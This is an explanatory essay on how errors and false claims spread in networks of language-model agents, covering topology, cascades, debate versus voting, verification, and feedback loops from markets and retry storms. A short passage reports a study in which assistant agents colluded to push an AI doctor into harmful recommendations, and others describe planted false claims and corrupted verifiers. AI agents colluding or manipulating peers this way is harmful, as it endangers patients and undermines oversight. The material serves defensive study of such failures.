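The nine models in Kohli's panel had an average error correlation of 0.39. At that level, even an unlimited number of agents would be right only about 86% of the time in this example. Kohli's models judged a different kind of question, so the correlation does not transfer directly, but the range of suitable networks disappears at correlations well below those researchers have measured.

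This extension covers only the vote, not the extra damage that a false claim can do when several agents start with it.

### Does each new link add exposure?

The upper limit on neighbours assumes that each new link adds as much exposure as every earlier one. If each sender instead divides a fixed total influence *b* among its readers, an infectious agent causes *qb* further adoptions whether it has 8 readers or 30. The threshold is then the same for every topology, so the limit disappears.

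In their simulations of this case, Niu and colleagues set *b* to 1.8, which gives growth numbers of 0.3, 0.6 and 1.2 for the three values of *q*. For the two lower values, a developer can add as many links as the vote needs. For the highest value, changing the links cannot bring the team below the threshold, so the developer has to make agents more sceptical, correct them sooner or have them send less. The network still affected how far a claim spread in a single run. With *q* = 2/3, the claim reached seven or more agents in 16% to 28% of runs, depending on the number of neighbours.

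A limit on how much each agent can send would produce a fixed budget, and so would readers who give each message less weight when they have more to read. Fukushima (2026), in *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding*, measured the second effect with almost 32,000 prompts to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Each prompt contained a claim and a varying number of messages for and against it. Each message counted for less as the number of messages rose, and going from 3 messages to 10 increased their combined weight by only about a fifth, which is close to a fixed budget.

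Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, found that Mistral-7B's decisions to share political posts depended on both the number and the fraction of accounts that had shared them. They showed the model a post, told it how many of the accounts it followed had shared the post, and asked whether it would share it too. When 2 of 10 accounts had shared a post, the model did so at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 had, it did so between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post, even though the fraction was the same. The number alone did not determine the decision either, since sharing became more likely than not at about 6 or 7 accounts out of 20, but at about 12 to 18 out of 152.

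More links did not always help a post to spread. In simulated networks of 1,000 agents, three of the four posts spread more easily when agents had an average of five contacts than when they had two. The exception was a post in favour of gun rights, which needed about 3% of agents to share it at the start to reach half of the sparser network, compared with 6% in the denser one. An agent with three contacts shared this post 82% of the time after only one of them had, compared with at most 23% for the other posts. Extra contacts can help a post spread if agents need to see several others share it, but where one is usually enough, contacts who have not shared the post may mainly weaken the influence of the one who has.

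Both studies used small models, and Baumann and Starnini told theirs to maximize engagement on social media, which is not how most teams of agents work. Still, neither result fits the assumption that every link adds the same exposure, so the upper limits in the table of *q* values are probably too strict for agents like these.

Fukushima also tested whether having each agent read fewer of the others could protect a group from a wrong consensus. He calculated from measurements of single agents that a group of 32 would no longer settle on the wrong answer once each agent read an average of fewer than 6.4 of the other 31. This prediction, which he recorded in advance, failed. Even when three quarters of the agents started with the right answer, that answer prevailed only 28% to 45% of the time.

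The problem was the wording of the claims. Before reading any messages, the model leaned towards one answer depending on what a claim asserted, regardless of whether it was true. The claims in the group experiment were less favourable to the right answer than the calculation had assumed. When Fukushima used each claim's own starting bias, the same method reproduced the results. Reducing the number of links therefore did not compensate for a bias that all the agents shared. Fukushima did not detect this bias in a model with 70 billion parameters.

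### Six agents with stated reliabilities

Niu and colleagues tested how false claims spread among six copies of grok-4.3, using 36 invented tasks with two possible answers each. Every agent had a private source with a stated reliability between 74% and 90%. The researchers gave one agent a false answer, which its neighbours received with a stated reliability of 80%.

In all three networks, an average of one third of the first agent's neighbours adopted the false answer directly from it. The average number that adopted it therefore rose with the number of neighbours, from 0.67 in a ring, where each agent had two, to 1.33 with four and 1.67 in a full mesh, with five.

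The model followed the stated reliabilities in all 420 of its decisions. Of the six agents, the two whose sources had reliabilities of 74% and 78% accepted the false answer, the one with a source at 80% said it was unsure, and the other three kept the right answer. The averages are the number of neighbours multiplied by one third. This confirms that an extra link adds exposure when the prompt presents every message in the same way, but it is little evidence of how often agents would believe each other without stated reliabilities.

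Only 12 of the tasks ran until the claim stopped spreading. In those, an average of 20% of the other five agents eventually adopted it in the ring, and 33% did in each of the two denser networks. No more than a third could adopt it, because only a third of agents had a source weaker than the claim's. Four neighbours per agent were enough for the claim to reach all of those agents, so adding a fifth made no difference.

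The experiment did not measure how much the extra links would have improved a vote, so it tests only one of the theorem's two requirements. It does not show whether an intermediate number of neighbours is best for real agents.

### Sparse networks of real agents

*Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured both the harm and the benefit of extra links between agents. Six GPT-3.5 agents with different roles answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The researchers started with a fully connected network and removed links at random until only a chain remained.

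In one experiment, researchers made one agent give a wrong answer to 500 questions that the team had answered correctly, and gave one agent the right answer to 500 questions that the team had got wrong. They then measured how often each change reversed the team's final result. The effect of a planted error was up to 19% smaller in a chain of agents than in a fully connected network, but the effect of a planted right answer was 10.5% larger in the fully connected network than in the chain. The team's accuracy was highest with a moderate number of links between agents.

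The measure gives less weight to agents with many links, so the raw differences between the chain and the full network are probably larger than these percentages. The main limitation is that all the networks were one-way. Each agent could read only the agents before it in a fixed order, so no message could return to the agent that wrote it. The spectral radius was therefore zero in every network, and the results concern errors passed forward through the network. They show that a moderate number of links can be best even without a feedback loop, but not what number would be best when agents answer each other.

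Which links a team has may also matter more than how many. Shen and colleagues recommend many links around accurate agents and few around error-prone ones, and they built a program that predicts a suitable network for each question. Two existing methods for removing unnecessary links did no better than random networks of moderate density. *Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Consensus* (2026) describes a method that changes the links as the agents work, based on their current reasoning. It reports better results than fully connected debate, with fewer tokens. Choosing links this way requires some idea of which agents are right, and a program that could judge that reliably could simply pick the best answer.

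### How false claims differ from bank losses

When more banks share a loss, each bears less of it, but a false claim stays just as false however many agents read it. Jackson and Pernoud point out that extra contacts can stop a chain of bank failures, whereas they only help a disease or an idea spread further. This does not fully hold for agents, because the results with Llama and Mistral show that a message can lose influence when it competes with others. But an agent that adopts a claim usually passes on all of it, while a bank passes on only the part of a loss that it does not absorb.

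Evidence also differs from a bank's spare cash in that it can be reused. A bank that has used 1.5 of its spare 2 to cover one loss cannot cover another of the same size, but an agent that has found a reliable source against a claim can use it every time the claim returns and send it to the other agents. Links between agents carry corrections as well as errors, so removing a link can make a team less safe even if it slows the spread of false claims.

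The bank model's result about separate groups applies better to AI agents. Suppose each of 32 agents adopts the majority answer among itself and its neighbours. In a full mesh, an error that 12 agents hold disappears after one round, but an error that 20 agents hold spreads to all 32.

The result changes if the agents are divided into four separate groups of eight. If the 12 mistaken agents are split evenly between two groups, both groups adopt the wrong answer, and 16 agents end up wrong instead of none. But if 20 mistaken agents are spread over three groups, the fourth group keeps the right answer. A developer who mainly expects isolated errors should let agents compare answers widely. One who expects shared errors has a reason to keep one group apart until the end, preferably with different sources, and to investigate if its answer differs.

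## How discussion can correct or entrench an error

A discussion among agents is a feedback loop, because each agent reads replies that its own earlier messages have influenced. Suppose a research agent for the morning report finds a forecast of higher demand in a trade magazine whose forecasts are right two thirds of the time. It tells two other agents, which have no information of their own and repeat the forecast in their notes. If the research agent later treats those notes as two more sources, it will count the same forecast three times.

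With nothing else to go on, one such source makes the odds 2 to 1 in favour of higher demand, a probability of 67%. Each further independent source would double the odds, so three would make them 8 to 1, or 89%. The agent's confidence has risen from 67% to 89% without anyone looking at new evidence. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, says that consensus through mutual persuasion "adds confidence without adding evidence".

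Discussion helps when it brings in evidence or an argument the group lacked. A second magazine with its own data would raise the odds to 4 to 1 if it agreed with the first, and return them to 1 to 1 if it disagreed. An argument can help even more if the other agents can check it. For example, if one agent notices that the forecast is for last year, the others can check the date and reject the forecast, however many agents have repeated it.

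Repetition can be hard to recognize once agents have summarized each other's summaries. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents that all read the same feed accepted a rumour more than half the time, both when they voted and when a judge with access to the original material reviewed the case. The paper suggests that each summary should record which evidence supports a conclusion and which connections an agent has added.

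### When agents choose one after another

Errors can become entrenched even if every agent reasons correctly. The economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed this in 1992 with a model in which people choose, one after another, between two options. Each person has a private clue that is right two thirds of the time, and can see the earlier choices but not the clues behind them. Anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin.

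The first agent follows its clue. The second does the same if its clue agrees with the first agent's choice, and otherwise tosses a coin. If both choose A, the third agent knows that the first agent's clue favoured A and that the second agent's probably did too. A clue for B would cancel only the first agent's clue, so the third agent chooses A either way. Its choice therefore reveals nothing about its own clue, the fourth agent faces the same situation, and every later agent chooses A too. Economists call this an information cascade.

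If the first two agents choose differently, the second agent's clue must have contradicted the first's. The two clues cancel out, so the third agent is in the same position as the first.

Now suppose that A is the right answer. The first two agents both choose A with probability

2/3 × (2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2) = 5/9,

and both choose B with probability

1/3 × (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2) = 2/9.

In the remaining 2/9 of cases, they disagree and the process restarts. The group therefore ends up in the wrong cascade with probability

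(2/9) / (5/9 + 2/9) = 2/7,

or about 29%.

No matter how many agents take part, the group is right only 71% of the time, compared with 67% for a single agent. If the agents voted independently, 15 of them would be right 91% of the time, and 101 more than 99.9% of the time. Choosing in sequence leaves almost all of the agents' information unused, because there is a 95% chance that a cascade has begun by the time the fourth agent has chosen.

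If each agent revealed its clue as well as its choice, later agents could count all the clues, and a long sequence of agents would be as accurate as a vote. An agent that understood the process would know that a cascade is weak evidence. The odds that the cascade is right stay at 5 to 2 however long it gets, so a new source that is right 80% of the time would be enough to change that agent's choice. But an agent that mistook ten identical choices for ten independent clues would put the odds at 1,024 to 1 and ignore the new source.

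People deviate from the model by relying on their own information more often than would be best for them, according to a review of such experiments cited in *Learning Through Imitation* (2026). This makes their own choices somewhat less accurate, but it lets later participants learn more from each choice.

### How readily language models follow a crowd

The song experiment by Hashemi and colleagues had the same structure as the cascade model, except that there was no right answer. It used 13 models and 168,480 agents. Each agent chose four of 48 newly generated songs by title, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. Some groups saw how many recommendations each song had, and for some of these groups the list was also sorted by popularity.

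With the counts alone, recommendations moved about nine times as far from the agents' independent taste as people's choices had in the original human experiment. With the list sorted by popularity, they moved about four times as far. For all 13 models in that sorted version, the first 30 agents' recommendations predicted a song's later success better than its independent appeal did.

Over time, 15 of the 16 human groups corrected themselves, and their later choices matched the songs' independent appeal more closely than their earlier ones. Among the language models, this match improved in some groups and worsened in others, and the average change was near zero when popular songs came first. More capable models followed the crowd less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level. The comparison is rough because the people listened to the songs and downloaded them, while the models read lyrics.

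Agents also converge when neither option is better. ScienceAlert's *1000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* describes a study of ten models from the Claude, GPT and Llama families. Agents started with one of two arbitrary options, saw all the others' choices, and chose again. Most models tended to switch to the more popular option, although nobody had asked them to agree.

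A group can even settle on an option that its members would not favour individually. In an experiment by the research group NERDS (2026), randomly paired agents each picked a word and earned a reward if the words matched. Some populations settled on the word their members had disfavoured when asked individually. Outcomes were more predictable in larger populations, but the population size needed to make the outcome practically certain ranged from two agents to about ten thousand.

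Following the crowd did not reduce accuracy in these experiments because there was no right answer. Debate experiments use questions that have one.

### Debate compared with a vote

In a multi-agent debate, several agents answer a question, then read each other's answers and revise their own over several rounds. The team's result is usually the majority answer after the last round. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, by Yilun Du and colleagues, made the original case for this method and reported that debate made answers more accurate.

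The final vote could explain much of such an improvement. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, therefore compared debate with a vote on the agents' first answers. They used teams of five agents and seven benchmarks, including arithmetic, medicine and common sense. These are the average accuracies:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote on the first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |
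| Debate, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Debate, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Two rounds through a central agent | 65.5% | 60.9% |

The plain vote had the highest average for both models, even though it needs only one answer from each agent and two rounds of debate need three. Combining the answers through a central agent did worse than using a single agent.

Qwen's result depends heavily on the arithmetic test, where the vote scored 99% and two rounds of debate scored 76%. On the other six benchmarks, the vote averaged 73.2% and debate 73.4%. With Llama, the vote still led debate by about 2.5 points when arithmetic was excluded.

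To explain why debate adds so little, Choi and colleagues model an agent's belief as a set of counts. An agent with a count of 2 for the right answer and 1 for a wrong one gives the right answer two thirds of the time. Whenever it reads another agent's answer, it adds 1 to the count for that answer. Suppose it reads the answer of an agent with the same counts. With probability 2/3 that answer is right, and the agent's chance of being right rises to 3/4. With probability 1/3 it is wrong, and the chance falls to 2/4. On average, the new chance is

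2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 2/4 = 2/3,

exactly what it was before. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. Discussion makes some groups more confident in the right answer and others more confident in a wrong one, but on average the agents are right as often as before.

Discussion before a majority vote can make the vote less accurate. If five agents are each right two thirds of the time and err independently, a majority vote is right 79% of the time. If they first talk until they all agree, and each agent's chance of being right stays the same, the vote is right only 67% of the time, because the agents are now all right or all wrong together.

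Choi and colleagues found that the agents' average accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round, as the theorem predicts. (Qwen's arithmetic is hard to reconcile with this, because after five rounds the team scored 67%, well below a single agent's 81%.)

The theorem assumes that agents only count answers and ignore the reasons behind them, which are the main thing debate is supposed to contribute. *Physics of Agents* (Zou, 2026) studied more than 10,000 groups of agents and found that discussion improved accuracy on mathematics questions, because agents with the correct answer influenced the others most. This is probably partly because agents can often check a mathematical argument themselves. On political statements, which they could not check in the same way, discussion often moved the groups' opinions to the political right.

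Even when accuracy improves, the agents may have benefited from reconsidering their answers rather than from hearing each other. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) compared the two in teams of ten copies of the same small model. On difficult mathematics and knowledge questions, agents that reconsidered their answers alone did better than those that debated. Shehata and Li (2026) report that in more complex tasks, including software repair, adding agents to teams of closely related models made wrong answers more stable instead of making right ones more likely.

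### Changing one's mind in the right direction

Debate improves accuracy only if agents abandon wrong answers often enough compared with right ones. Let *p* be the share of agents that are right, *b* the chance that a wrong agent switches to the right answer in one round, and *h* the chance that a right agent switches to a wrong one. Accuracy rises if

(1 − *p*)*b* > *ph*.

The more accurate the agents are before discussion, the more selective they must be about changing their answers. If half of them are right, *b* only has to be larger than *h*, but if 80% are right, *b* has to be more than four times as large as *h*, because right agents outnumber wrong ones four to one.

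In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) measured switches from wrong answers to right ones and from right answers to wrong ones. Four small models answered 2,500 multiple-choice questions, then saw the answers of six simulated peers, without reasons, and answered again.

| Model | Gave up a right answer when all peers were wrong | Corrected a wrong answer when all peers were right |
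|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.5% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.6% | 59.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 61.3% | 39.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 18.4% | 5.0% |
| All four | 62.9% | 51.5% |

Qu and colleagues conclude that models are much easier to mislead than to correct. Compared with a mixed group of peers, unanimously wrong peers misled models 47 percentage points more often, while unanimously right peers corrected them only 19 points more often.

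This overstates the difference. In the mixed group, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one, so the group already favoured the right answer, which left less room for improvement. The overall rates in the table, 63% and 52%, are closer together, and Qwen followed its peers in both directions. Qu and colleagues also point out that the questions a model first got wrong were probably harder.

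The mixed group is closer to a real discussion. In that group, Qwen gave up 4.1% of its right answers and corrected 55.6% of its wrong ones. If those rates held, discussion would improve any team that was less than about 93% accurate. At Llama's rates of 17.8% and 44.0%, discussion would help only teams below about 71%. Mistral gave up more than half of its right answers, but it also changed 44% of its answers when all six peers said they were unsure. Much of its switching was therefore due to instability rather than conformity.

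Two common prompting methods did not make the models reliably more selective. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced harmful changes only when all the peers were wrong. Asking the models to reflect before giving a final answer made them less likely to change any answer, right or wrong.

Choi and colleagues simulated perfect selectivity by preventing agents from changing an answer once it was right. Qwen's average after five rounds rose from about 71% to 83%, six points above the plain vote. A real team cannot do this because it would need to know the right answer already. When the researchers had agents keep any answer that matched the majority, or sometimes adopt the majority answer, debate reached about 76%, slightly below the plain vote.

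### Keeping the first answers

In the cascade model, the group would avoid most of its errors if agents committed to their answers before seeing the others' choices. If 15 agents answered privately and then all followed the majority, the group would be right 91% of the time instead of 71%.

The system has to store the answers agents give before the discussion and use them, either by counting them as the vote or by treating disagreement among them as a warning. Having agents write down their answers first is not enough. In the experiment by Qu and colleagues, every model had done so and its answer remained in the conversation, but the models still changed most of their right answers when their peers unanimously gave a wrong one.

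*Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (2026) found that when agents consulted each other on medical questions, they agreed more often, but their agreement became a poorer guide to when they should leave a decision to a doctor. The paper also cites an audit of six medical agent frameworks in which discussion suppressed correct minority opinions, so a doctor who saw only the final consensus would not know that one agent had been right.

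*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found similar failures in records of agents at work. Of 2,677 records with a faulty group decision, 1,913 contained premature consensus. In 1,053 of these, agents agreed because others did, without checking, and in 571 an early answer or a dominant agent determined the outcome. Groups in 834 records had the opposite problem and switched back and forth between answers without new evidence. A fixed vote on the first answers would prevent both problems, but it would also lose any corrections that discussion would have produced.

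### Checking against something outside the discussion

*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* tested several ways to keep false claims from gaining support as agents talk. Saeid Jamshidi had six agents, based on GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, discuss 1,317 factual questions for five rounds. In some runs, Jamshidi planted false claims in one or two agents or corrupted the program that verified claims.

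Without planted errors, about 0.6% of the agents' claims were false in both the first and fifth rounds. Over the same rounds, the share rose from 8.2% to 14.6% when one agent spread false claims, and from 8.9% to 16.4% when the verifier was corrupted. Discussion therefore amplified a steady supply of planted errors but not the agents' own rare ones. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain, because another table in the paper gives 1.8% for runs without planted errors.

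More discussion increased the share of false claims in the runs with planted errors, from 8.2% after one round to 11.8% after five and 16.1% after ten. Even so, a team is not necessarily worse than a single agent. In the paper's main comparison, the unprotected team made false claims 11.8% of the time and a single agent 13.1%, though the team used about six times as many tokens.

| Protection | False claims after five rounds |
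|---|---|
| None | 11.8% |
| Isolating unreliable agents | 10.4% |
| Giving unreliable agents less weight | 9.7% |
| Verifying claims against outside evidence | 8.9% |
| All of these, with limits on communication | 7.2% |

Outside verification was the most effective single measure, and corrupting the verifier did the most damage. When every agent trusts the verifier, its errors can spread to the whole team along with its corrections. Jamshidi's verifier agreed with human annotators on 93% of a sample of 1,000 claims, so it was good but still made mistakes.

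Verification is easiest when an authoritative source already covers the question. *Many to One Adversarial Consensus Exposing Multi Agent Collusion* tested an AI doctor on only 50 questions. Assistant agents worked together to make the doctor give harmful recommendations, and succeeded in up to 100% of cases. A verifier that compared each decision with clinical guidelines restored the doctor's accuracy to 100%.

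A checker may not use the evidence available to it, as the judge that accepted rumours shows. *VeriHarness* (2026) therefore gives its checker specific tasks for claims that all the agents accept. The checker recalculates figures from the raw data, compares the agents' shared interpretation with the original files, and looks for requirements that every agent missed.

This checker sees the other agents' conclusions and tries to disprove them. Alternatively, a checker could receive only the question and the sources and reach its own answer, which is then compared with the others. The results from Qu and colleagues support hiding the conclusions, since models changed their answers even when they were shown other answers without reasons. But a checker that works only from the question and the sources may never examine the step where the team went wrong. For the morning report, one agent could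 recalculate the demand figure without seeing the draft, and another could then check the draft line by line against the sources.

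## Feedback through prices, retries and shared resources

Agents can form a feedback loop without exchanging messages. Each only has to react to something the others change, such as a price, a queue or the stock in a warehouse. The morning report was part of such a loop when shops ordered stock because of it and their orders appeared as demand in the next day's data. The system can fail even when every agent correctly follows a sensible rule.

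Researchers at the Fraunhofer Institute for Open Communication Systems treat such risk as a property of the whole system, according to Help Net Security's *When AI agents interact, risk can emerge without warning*. They classify it by the structure of the agents' interaction, regardless of which models the agents use. One of their scenarios is an electricity grid with agents at the household, national and cross-border levels.

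Suppose 10,000 households each have an agent that charges the car when electricity is cheapest. If the price drops at 2 a.m., all 10,000 cars start charging at once. At 7 kilowatts each, they add 70 megawatts of demand. The price jumps, the agents all stop, and the price drops again.

### Two sellers and one book

The biologist Michael Eisen described an unusually clear example of feedback through prices in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011), which the AI Incident Database has preserved. A member of his lab wanted to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91.

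Eisen followed the prices and worked out both sellers' rules. Once a day, the first seller set its price to 0.9983 times the second seller's, just below it. Some hours later, the second seller set its price to 1.270589 times the first seller's. Eisen suspected that the second seller did not own the book and planned to buy the other copy if a customer ordered, so it needed a higher price to make a profit.

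A full round therefore multiplied both prices by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268.

This is the loop gain. At one round a day, prices doubled about every three days. Eisen saw the second seller's price at $3,536,675.57 and later at its peak of $23,698,655.93. Applying this gain to the earlier price for eight more rounds gives the peak to within $100. If the loop started at about $134.97, the price to which the second seller later returned, it had been running for around seven weeks by then. It ended when somebody noticed and the first seller's price dropped to $106.23.

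Changing one factor would have stopped the growth only if the first seller had undercut its rival by more than 21%, or the second had cut its markup from 27% to less than 0.2%. Neither change is attractive, and neither would have produced a sensible price, because the price shrinks towards zero when the gain is even slightly below one. If both sellers had used the factor 0.9983, the price would have halved about every 200 rounds.

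The real defect was that both rules depended only on the other seller's price. Suppose the first seller had instead averaged its usual price with a fixed estimate of the book's value, say $100. Half of the price would then be $50 whatever the rival did, and the gain would fall to 0.634. By the formula for a standing error, the first seller's price would settle at

50 / (1 − 0.634) ≈ $137,

and the second seller's at about $174. A maximum price would also have worked. With a limit of $200, the first seller would have stopped there and the second at about $254. Eisen points out that neither program had any check on whether its prices were sane.

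### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5% to 6% within a few minutes and recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. The staffs of two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission, reported their findings in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010). *The Flash Crash: High-Frequency Trading in an Electronic Market*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the report's main sequence of events and adds an analysis of every trade in the market where the crash began. The two accounts are not fully independent, because the regulators relied partly on an early version of the paper.

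At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The value of an E-mini follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The program was set to sell 9% of the market's trading volume in the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

This rule normally keeps a large sale from overwhelming a market, since high volume usually means many buyers. But that afternoon, much of the buying came from high-frequency traders, who bought from the selling program and soon sold again, often to each other. The same contracts counted towards the volume each time they changed hands, so the program sold faster. *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash* calls this the "hot potato" effect and says that it probably increased the program's effect on prices. The research agent made a similar mistake when it counted its own forecast three times.

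If each contract the program sells leads to *m* trades in the next minute, including the original sale, the program responds by selling another 0.09*m* contracts, so the loop gain is 0.09*m*. If *m* is 5, the gain is 0.45 and the loop nearly doubles the program's sales. Sales keep growing until the order runs out only if the gain exceeds 1, which requires *m* to be above 11. Even below that level, the loop can do harm by concentrating the sales in a few minutes.

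Buyers also had too little money to absorb the sales. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the accounts they classed as intermediaries, including the high-frequency traders, never held more than 6,000 contracts in total. By 2:45:28, the program had sold about 35,000, and offers to buy had fallen to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day.

During the crash, the relationship between prices and the high-frequency traders' holdings was the same as on the three previous days. They did not need to malfunction to contribute to the crash. According to Kyle, they first slowed the decline by buying and then worsened it by selling what they had bought, but their holdings were too small to have caused or prevented the crash.

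### Disputed causes

Five years after the crash, the US government accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to it. He had placed large sell orders he intended to cancel, a practice called spoofing that makes it look as though many people want to sell. According to Fortune (2016), these orders totaled about $200 million, more than a fifth of all orders in the period. A judge sentenced him to a year of home detention. In *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing* (2020), the Los Angeles Times wrote only that his trades "may have contributed" to the crash.

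Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, consider it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash. They examined every order in the E-mini market, including those that never led to a trade. Sarao's orders were far from the current price, and on the days they studied, imbalances among such distant orders had almost no relationship with later price changes. They find the regulators' explanation, a large and badly executed sale in a nervous market, consistent with the data. But they cannot rule out that some trading programs reacted to distant orders, because the programs' rules are secret.

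Another explanation is that the links between markets failed. Traders normally buy a share on the exchange where it is cheaper and sell it where it is more expensive, which brings the prices back together. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, present evidence that this trading broke down, leaving the large seller with only the buyers in its own market. In an article for INSEAD Knowledge, they add that the stocks whose prices first diverged between exchanges were also the first to crash. If this is right, the problem was partly too little connection between markets. Working links would have spread the sale over more buyers, much as a loss does less damage when many banks can each absorb a small part.

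These explanations are compatible. A large sale could have started the decline, the volume rule could have accelerated it, and the loss of links between markets could have prevented other markets from absorbing the selling. One crash is not enough evidence to determine how much each contributed.

### Five seconds without trading

At 2:45:28, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange automatically paused E-mini trading for five seconds. The exchange does this when a chain of waiting stop orders would move the price by more than six index points. A stop order is an instruction to sell once the price falls to a certain level, so each sale can push the price low enough to trigger the next. People and programs can still place, change or cancel orders during the pause, and trading restarts with an auction that sets a single price.

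The pause interrupted both loops, because stop orders could not trigger each other and, with no trades, the selling program had no new volume to follow. The pause also gave buyers time to respond to a price that had fallen nearly 5% in three and a half minutes. Prices stabilized as soon as trading resumed, and by 2:55 the E-mini had fully recovered.

Shares in individual companies kept falling after the E-mini had started to recover. Accenture, a consulting company, fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, then returned to $39.51 a minute later. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. CME Group (2010), which owns the Chicago exchange, argued that all the connected markets should adopt similar pauses and the same price limits.

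The timing strongly suggests that the pause helped, but Aldrich and colleagues found that the labeling of trade reports changed at nearly the same moment. Reports of trades in a large fund that follows the S&P 500 had been arriving later and later since the crash began. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the reporting system began to label them as late, and prices started to recover. Traders may have stopped buying because they could not trust the figures and returned once they knew which ones were old. Alternatively, the delay may have been only a symptom of heavy trading. Aldrich and colleagues also leave open the possibility that the pause helped by making it possible to correct the data.

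### Retry storms

A program that gets no answer from another program usually tries again. This works well for a brief fault, but if the other program is overloaded, each retry adds to the load.

Suppose a lead agent asks a research agent for a sales figure, the research agent calls a search tool, and the tool queries a database. If each of the three makes up to three attempts, one request can reach a failing database 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times. Three attempts is the default maximum in software from AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business. With five layers, one request can reach the database 243 times, as the software company Nextpoint notes in a summary of Amazon's advice. Amazon recommends retrying at only one layer, which would limit each request to three database queries.

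Overload can also spread between machines that do the same job. Suppose four servers each run at 80% of capacity. If one fails, the other three have to run at 107%, and they fail too. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* describes this domino effect and defines a cascading failure as one that grows through positive feedback. (A cascade in the sense used so far can also occur without a closed loop.)

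Sometimes a feedback loop keeps the overload going after its trigger, such as a burst of traffic, has gone. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) introduced a framework for these cases, known as metastable failures. Huang, Magnusson and colleagues searched public incident reports and studied 22 such failures in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*. At least 4 of the 15 major AWS outages over a decade were metastable.

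Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, simulated a single server that could handle 35 requests per time step and normally received 30. Clients repeated any request that had gone unanswered for four steps. The system recovered after a small surge in demand, but after a larger one the backlog grew without limit, even though demand had returned to 30.

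The point of no return is a queue of about 140 requests, which is what the server can handle in four steps (4 × 35). Below that, nearly every request gets an answer before its client tries again, and the queue shrinks by 5 per step. Above it, every client sends its request at least twice, so the server receives at least 60 requests per step and the queue grows by at least 25. About half the requests the server handles are then duplicates, so it completes fewer than 20 useful ones per step. As waits get longer, clients make third and fourth attempts. If demand doubles to 60 for five steps, the queue reaches 125 and can still recover, but after ten steps it is at least 250 and too long to recover.

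Both sides of this loop act to restore normal service. The clients repeat requests so that none gets lost, and the server works through its queue in order. Farahbakhsh and colleagues define the underlying fault as a cycle in which components that are each stabilizing on their own destabilize one another. Testing the client or the server alone would not reveal this fault.

Limiting attempts per request reduces the damage but does not remove the fault. If clients try each request only twice, the server still receives 60 requests per step. Limiting total retries can work. If retries can add at most 10% to the original requests, the server receives no more than 33 per step, and any queue eventually empties. AWS's software includes a quota that blocks further retries when retries keep failing.

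Farahbakhsh and colleagues also found that exponential backoff, in which clients wait longer after each failed attempt, eliminates the failure. They prefer putting retries in a separate queue and serving original requests first, because the server can always handle 30 requests per step and no client has to wait longer. The server must be able to tell retries from original requests, which may be harder with language-model agents because an agent might word its second request differently.

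### How delay turns correction into oscillation

A damping loop can also fail if its corrections arrive late. Suppose a purchasing agent finds that a warehouse is 100 units short. Every day it orders the usual amount plus whatever is missing, and deliveries take three days. It orders an extra 100 units on the first day, and again on the second and third days because the warehouse is still 100 short. When all three deliveries have arrived, the warehouse has 200 units too many. The agent then cuts its orders for several days, because each cut takes three days to affect the stock, and a week after the first delivery the warehouse is 400 units short.

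Ordering only part of the missing amount each day makes the swings smaller. If a delivery takes *D* days, the swings die out only if the agent corrects less than a share

2 sin(180° / (4*D* − 2))

of the shortage per day. At exactly this share, the swings stay the same size.

| Delivery time | Largest share of the shortage to correct per day |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 200% |
| 2 days | 100% |
| 3 days | 62% |
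| 5 days | 35% |
| 10 days | 17% |

The longer the delay, the weaker the correction has to be. But the agent can avoid this trade-off by subtracting the orders already on their way. It would then order 100 extra units once, and the shortage would end after three days. The same remedy applies to any agent that acts again before it sees the effect of its last action, such as one that starts more servers every minute while the previous ones are still loading.

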